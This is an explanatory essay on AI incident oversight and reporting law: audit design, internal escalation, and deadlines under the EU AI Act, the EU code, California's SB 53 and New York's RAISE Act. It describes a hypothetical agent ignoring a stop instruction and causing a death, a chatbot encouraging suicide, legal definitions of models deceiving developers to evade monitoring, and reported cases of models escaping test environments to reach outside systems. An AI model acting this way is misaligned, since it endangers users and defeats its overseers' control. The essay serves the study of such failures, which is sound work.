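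The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms similarly. A company could meet every December deadline by forming a team with no power to halt anything and hiring an auditor who sees only what managers choose to show.

Who hires the auditor matters, because an auditor who depends on the chief executive for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. US law has addressed this problem in finance since 2002 by making a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the outside auditor. The AI companies could give their new board committees the same job.

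Auditors can check whether reports reach the right people, though they work too slowly to catch a live fault. One way is to pick closed findings at random and trace each from the alarm to the repair. If an auditor traces 60 findings and all of them reached the right person on time, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of all closed findings that didn't is about 5 percent. If the auditor traces only 20, with the same result, the limit is about 14 percent.

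### Raw findings or summaries?

Some of these problems would shrink if everyone in the company could read the raw findings. A wide audience may include someone who recognizes the cause. For example, when complaints about Claude jumped in August 2025, a colleague who saw both the complaints and that day's server change might have linked the two. A finding that hundreds of people have seen is also harder to suppress. Wide access also protects people who use an anonymous channel, because a manager can easily guess who reported a finding that only four people knew about.

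The objections are serious, though. Raw findings contain people's most private conversations, and a leaked transcript could harm the user the company was trying to protect. The findings also take time to read. If reviewers confirm 90 harmful conversations a day and 200 employees spend two minutes on each, the reading takes 600 hours of work a day, over six times what it took to review all the flags in the earlier example.

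People are also less likely to act when they think others know. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. This was a laboratory experiment, but a message to a channel with 200 members carries the same risk. That is a strong reason to give each finding one named owner, however many people can see it.

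Summaries avoid most of these problems, but their writers decide what readers learn. By the time a finding reaches the board, three people may each have softened it a little. Anthropic and OpenAI both compromised in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic promised to share summaries of its risk reports with regular staff and fuller versions with a smaller group, while OpenAI let employees request a summary of test results, with limits on sensitive details.

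A company can give everyone who works on the product an index of deployment findings that lists each finding's type, severity, age, owner and status, without any conversation text. It can let the finding's owner, the safety team and the auditor open the transcripts, and record who does. The board committee can receive summaries from the safety team, unedited by the product owner, and may ask for the underlying record.

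### One finding, from alarm to audit

Suppose a new version of the chatbot agrees too readily with distressed users and encourages suicide in ten conversations an hour. The company uses the severity levels above, and its safety lead can order a return to the previous version.

| Time | Event | Who now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The release goes out | Nobody |
| 18:40 | A control chart raises an alarm | Reviewer on duty, a clinician |
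| 19:10 | The reviewer finds encouragement of suicide in two of the five highest-scoring conversations and declares Level 1 | Safety lead, who answers at once |
| 19:15 | The on-call engineer hasn't answered, so the software calls the backup | Backup engineer, at 19:18 |
| 19:30 | The product owner objects, because a customer needs the release the next morning, but the safety lead orders the reversal | Chief executive, who receives the objection |
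| 20:20 | The old version is back in use | Everyone above |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The safety lead sends a one-page account | Chair of the board committee, and the lawyers who decide on reports to authorities |
| The following Tuesday | The safety team and the product owner agree on repairs, each with a name and a date | Everyone with access to the index |
| A month later | The internal auditor traces the incident | The full board committee |

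The harm lasts six hours and 20 minutes and affects about 63 conversations. If the on-call engineer had been the only contact and had seen the message at eight the next morning, it would have affected about 127 more conversations. Waiting four hours for the chief executive to approve the reversal would have added 40. The largest remaining delay is the four hours and 40 minutes before the alarm, which a more sensitive chart could shorten.

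Each recipient needs something different from the same finding. The engineer needs the version number and an instruction to roll it back. The safety lead needs the transcripts. The chief executive needs to know the objection, the downsides of each choice, and when to expect the next update. Meanwhile, other reviewers have to look for the users in the affected conversations, because rolling back the release doesn't help anyone already in danger.

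The auditor asks why the first engineer didn't answer, whether anyone pressed the safety lead to wait, and whether the product team has written the test it promised. If the test is a week overdue, the auditor's report to the board committee lists the delay and the name of the person who was supposed to write the test.

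## Which authorities must be told, and how soon?

A company that finds a serious fault may also be legally required to tell a government. Four texts set the main deadlines for reporting AI incidents: the EU's AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They apply to different companies and harms, and two of them would not cover most of the dangerous chatbot conversations discussed so far.

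### The EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, to monitor the system for as long as it is in use. The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance. The article sets no interval for reviews and requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text after the amendments of July 2026.

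Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, "where applicable", the *deployer* (the organization using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law.

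The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead, which spares the provider from dealing with up to 27 national authorities.

Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A company that reverses a faulty release should therefore keep a copy of that release, its settings and its logs.

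These duties have little practical effect yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it is hard to say which systems they cover until the definitions apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and a summary by the European Parliament treat the obligations for high-risk systems as postponed. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

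The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the article interacts with other EU reporting duties.

### The code for general-purpose models

A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but the model behind it may fall under a separate part of the Act. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

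The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists four deadlines for the first report: two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. The company then updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

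### California and New York

The two state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that builds on someone else's model isn't covered, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's choices therefore matter beyond the state, as Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also points out.

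Both laws require reports of *critical safety incidents*, which come in four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

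A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text published by CounselStack. In New York it has 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

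Large developers must also report when nothing has gone wrong. They must send the state a summary of "any" assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the state. The summary's value therefore depends on how often and how thoroughly they make these assessments. Internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before the public can use it.

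| Text | Who reports | What triggers the report | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Signatory with a highly capable model | Serious incident involving the model | Signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
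| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Both states | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident with imminent danger to life | Discovery of the danger | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
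| Both states | Large frontier developer | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Fixed schedule | Every 3 months, unless agreed otherwise | The same two state offices |

China sets much shorter deadlines for cybersecurity incidents. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively major incident, and most other network operators have four hours. These rules would cover an AI service that attackers had broken into, but they weren't written for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

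### One incident under four texts

Suppose that in the winter of 2028 an AI agent helps run a German city's heating network. A large American company that has signed the EU code developed both the agent and the frontier model behind it. The agent ignores an instruction to stop and shuts off the heating in one district for a night, and a resident dies. Three days later, the city's utility suspects that the agent was responsible. On day 5 it tells the developer and provides logs that make this likely. The developer's engineers confirm it on day 9.

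| Text | What starts the clock | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| Both states, if the agent endangers other cities | Developer discovers the danger on day 5 | Day 6 |
| RAISE Act | Developer has grounds for a reasonable belief on day 5 | Day 8 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Utility becomes aware on day 3 | Day 13 |
| EU code of practice | Developer becomes aware of its model's role on day 5 | Day 15 |
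| SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident on day 5 or day 9 | Day 20 or 24 |

The New York report is due on day 8, a day before the engineers reach their conclusion, so the company's lawyers need the utility's message on day 5. The company would have to report a death in Germany to New York and California because the RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, and SB 53's reporting rule applies wherever the harm occurs. Within the EU, the company would have to write to both the German authority and the AI Office, because critical infrastructure is an exception to the AI Office's exclusive role.

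If the utility's awareness doesn't count for Article 73, that deadline moves from day 13 to day 15. The utility would still have a problem, because it waited two days to inform the provider of the incident, and the Act requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider immediately.

Suppose the invented chatbot from the first section encourages a user's suicidal thoughts and the user dies. The EU code would give the developer ten days to report the death after learning of the model's role. Article 73 wouldn't apply because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Neither state law would normally apply either, since one death from bad advice is far below the catastrophic threshold and hardly counts as losing control of a model. A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to report annually from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services,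 but that count wouldn't reveal the death.

### When does a company "know"?

Every deadline for reporting an incident starts when someone learns about it, so a company that rarely reviews its AI's behavior will have later deadlines. Suppose the heating agent's developer hears nothing from the utility and learns of the death at its own review on day 60. It could then meet both deadlines by reporting to New York on day 63 and to California on day 75.

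The review interval can therefore matter more than the legal deadline. If reviews find every incident, a company with weekly reviews learns of one after three and a half days on average. The deadline for telling New York then falls, on average, six and a half days after the incident, and California's falls 18 and a half days after it. With a review every 13 weeks, the averages are 48 and a half days for New York and 60 and a half for California. Moving from quarterly to weekly reviews saves 42 days, while replacing California's deadline with New York's saves 12.

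TRENDS Group's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organizations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, 9 percent did.

Of the four texts, the AI Act does the most to address this problem, because Article 72 makes active monitoring a duty in itself. A provider that never monitored its system could meet its Article 73 deadline and still violate Article 72. The Act also mentions the deployer's awareness, which makes it harder for a provider to benefit from not asking its customers. But the Act sets no minimum monitoring frequency, so a regulator would have to show that a particular company's monitoring was disproportionately weak.

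The EU code asks signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police reports, news stories and social media, and to make it easy for users and business customers to report them. This helps identify harms that don't appear in the logs.

New York's law addresses a different delay, in which a company has the facts but puts off formally concluding that an incident occurred. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law doesn't say which trigger prevails, but the second would be pointless if a company could always wait for the first. The second trigger still doesn't cover facts the company would have found only by looking.

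California's reporting rule uses only the word "discovering", so a company could argue that discovery came only after its investigation. However, California and New York both require large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that promises weekly reviews and holds them quarterly could be penalized for breaking its own framework, even if it meets every reporting deadline. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are easier to follow than ones with a fixed schedule.

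American health privacy law treats a data breach as discovered on the first day that the organization knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI would count the reporting deadline for a missed incident from the day a competent review would have found it. Courts would then need to decide how often a competent company reviews its systems, and nobody has settled that yet.

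### What companies have reported so far

Outsiders know very little about compliance with SB 53. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual report on incidents, which will be anonymized and aggregated, is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

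It isn't clear which companies have to report, because coverage depends on training compute and many developers don't publish theirs. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of January 26, 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large one. New York will reduce this uncertainty by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements and publishing a list of those that file.

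Incidents inside the companies were the first prominent test of these laws. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and sets the threshold for property damage at $1 billion. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference to an incident like this.

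In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In its newsletter, OpenAI called for a duty to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would address both the late discovery of incidents and the law's weak coverage of events before release. For the duty to be useful, the law would also need a wider definition of a reportable incident, because otherwise monitoring could reveal an escape that nobody had to report.

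#### The EU's inquiries

In the EU, both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the companies but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organizations based in the EU.

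*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the European Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

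The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

Whether the Act covers such tests will affect deadlines as well as fines. If it does, a serious cyberattack by a model under test would probably fall under the code's five-day limit. If it doesn't, a company could wait until the model's release to report the attack, or never report it, even though the organization that the model broke into would suffer the same harm. That organization can't wait for a legal ruling, so the company has good reason to warn it immediately, whatever the Act requires.

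### Short deadlines or long ones?

New York's 72-hour deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over the RAISE Act, according to Fisher Phillips. The legislature argued that governments need prompt information about continuing and emerging risks. Other companies' systems may have the same fault, and police or regulators may be able to protect people whom the developer can't reach. A short deadline also gives managers less time to talk themselves out of reporting.

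The case for a longer deadline is that early findings are often wrong. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the Claude Code caching bug. A report filed on the third day might have attributed the bug to the wrong change, and writing it would have taken time away from fixing the bug.

Most of this conflict disappears if the first report can be incomplete. The AI Act explicitly allows that, both states accept amended reports, and the code calls for updates every four weeks. The first report to either state needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A company can usually write that in an hour or two and explain the cause later.

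Short deadlines produce more mistaken reports. Suppose ten developers each have five incidents a year that meet New York's standard of reasonable belief, and two more weeks of investigation would clear three of the five. With a 72-hour deadline, the state would receive 50 reports a year, 30 of them mistaken. With a 15-day deadline, it would receive 20. The extra 30 reports amount to about one every 12 days, which a small office could handle. But if developers had to report every conversation that might have contributed to self-harm, a single company, with over a billion weekly users, could send thousands of doubtful reports a week, and a short deadline would leave no time to check them.

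Fast reporting also has little value if the recipient doesn't act. Under the AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The reporting rules in California and New York require the state office to review reports but set no deadline. If New York's office took a month to read a report, the 72-hour rule would mainly preserve early evidence.

Federal policy may change the state deadlines. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. Both states also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state has designated it as at least substantially equivalent, but the White House Accord sets no such standard.

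### Public, shared or secret reports

A report to one government office doesn't automatically help anyone else. If the heating agent's developer reports the death to California, a rival with a similar agent may learn nothing useful from the state's anonymized annual summary. The rival may also wait a year for it, since an incident that the state reviews in January 2027 would normally first appear in the January 2028 report. New York will publish its first report that month too.

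Public databases could spread the lesson sooner, and they would let researchers count incidents and check whether regulators respond. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor and published a common reporting framework in February 2025. TRENDS Group points out that the framework isn't binding and mandatory reporting is rare outside the EU, so global data on AI failures remain incomplete. Existing databases rely heavily on news stories, which more often cover dramatic harms and famous companies.

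Full publication has drawbacks too. A detailed account of how a model got around its controls could help someone repeat it, and an account of a suicide could identify the person who died. Companies may also describe incidents more vaguely if competitors and journalists will read the reports. Anonymizing the reports doesn't fully solve this when few companies have to report. If only five developers file eight reports, readers could probably guess which company filed the report about stolen weights.

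A shared database with different levels of access would avoid much of this. Regulators could see the full reports, developers the type of fault and how to test for it, and the public timely counts of incidents by type and severity. EU drug regulators already pool reports of side effects across countries. For AI, the EU and US states would first have to agree on categories, because a "serious incident" under EU law often isn't a "critical safety incident" under California law.

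### Protecting those who report

A company that reports an incident creates a dated record of what it knew, and injured people may later use that record in court. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to define incidents narrowly or report as late as the law allows. Liability protection is meant to remove this incentive.

American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks protects companies from being sued for submitting a required report.

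Courts should not be able to use an incident report against the company that filed it, but the injured person should still be able to obtain the logs, test results and messages that show what happened. Companies would then have little reason to avoid reporting, and they would remain liable for the harm. If reporting also shielded a company from paying for the harm, a developer could release a risky product, report the first death within the deadline and leave the family without compensation.

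New York and California already offer some protection by keeping reports out of public records. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let private individuals sue over violations, but it leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim can still sue under ordinary law. The Act's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer must report but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't.

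Employees who report incidents risk their jobs, so they need whistleblower protections. The final RAISE Act omits the protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 has them, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). These gaps also weaken the reporting deadlines, because if managers decide that an incident doesn't meet the definition, the state may never hear of it unless an employee can safely report it.
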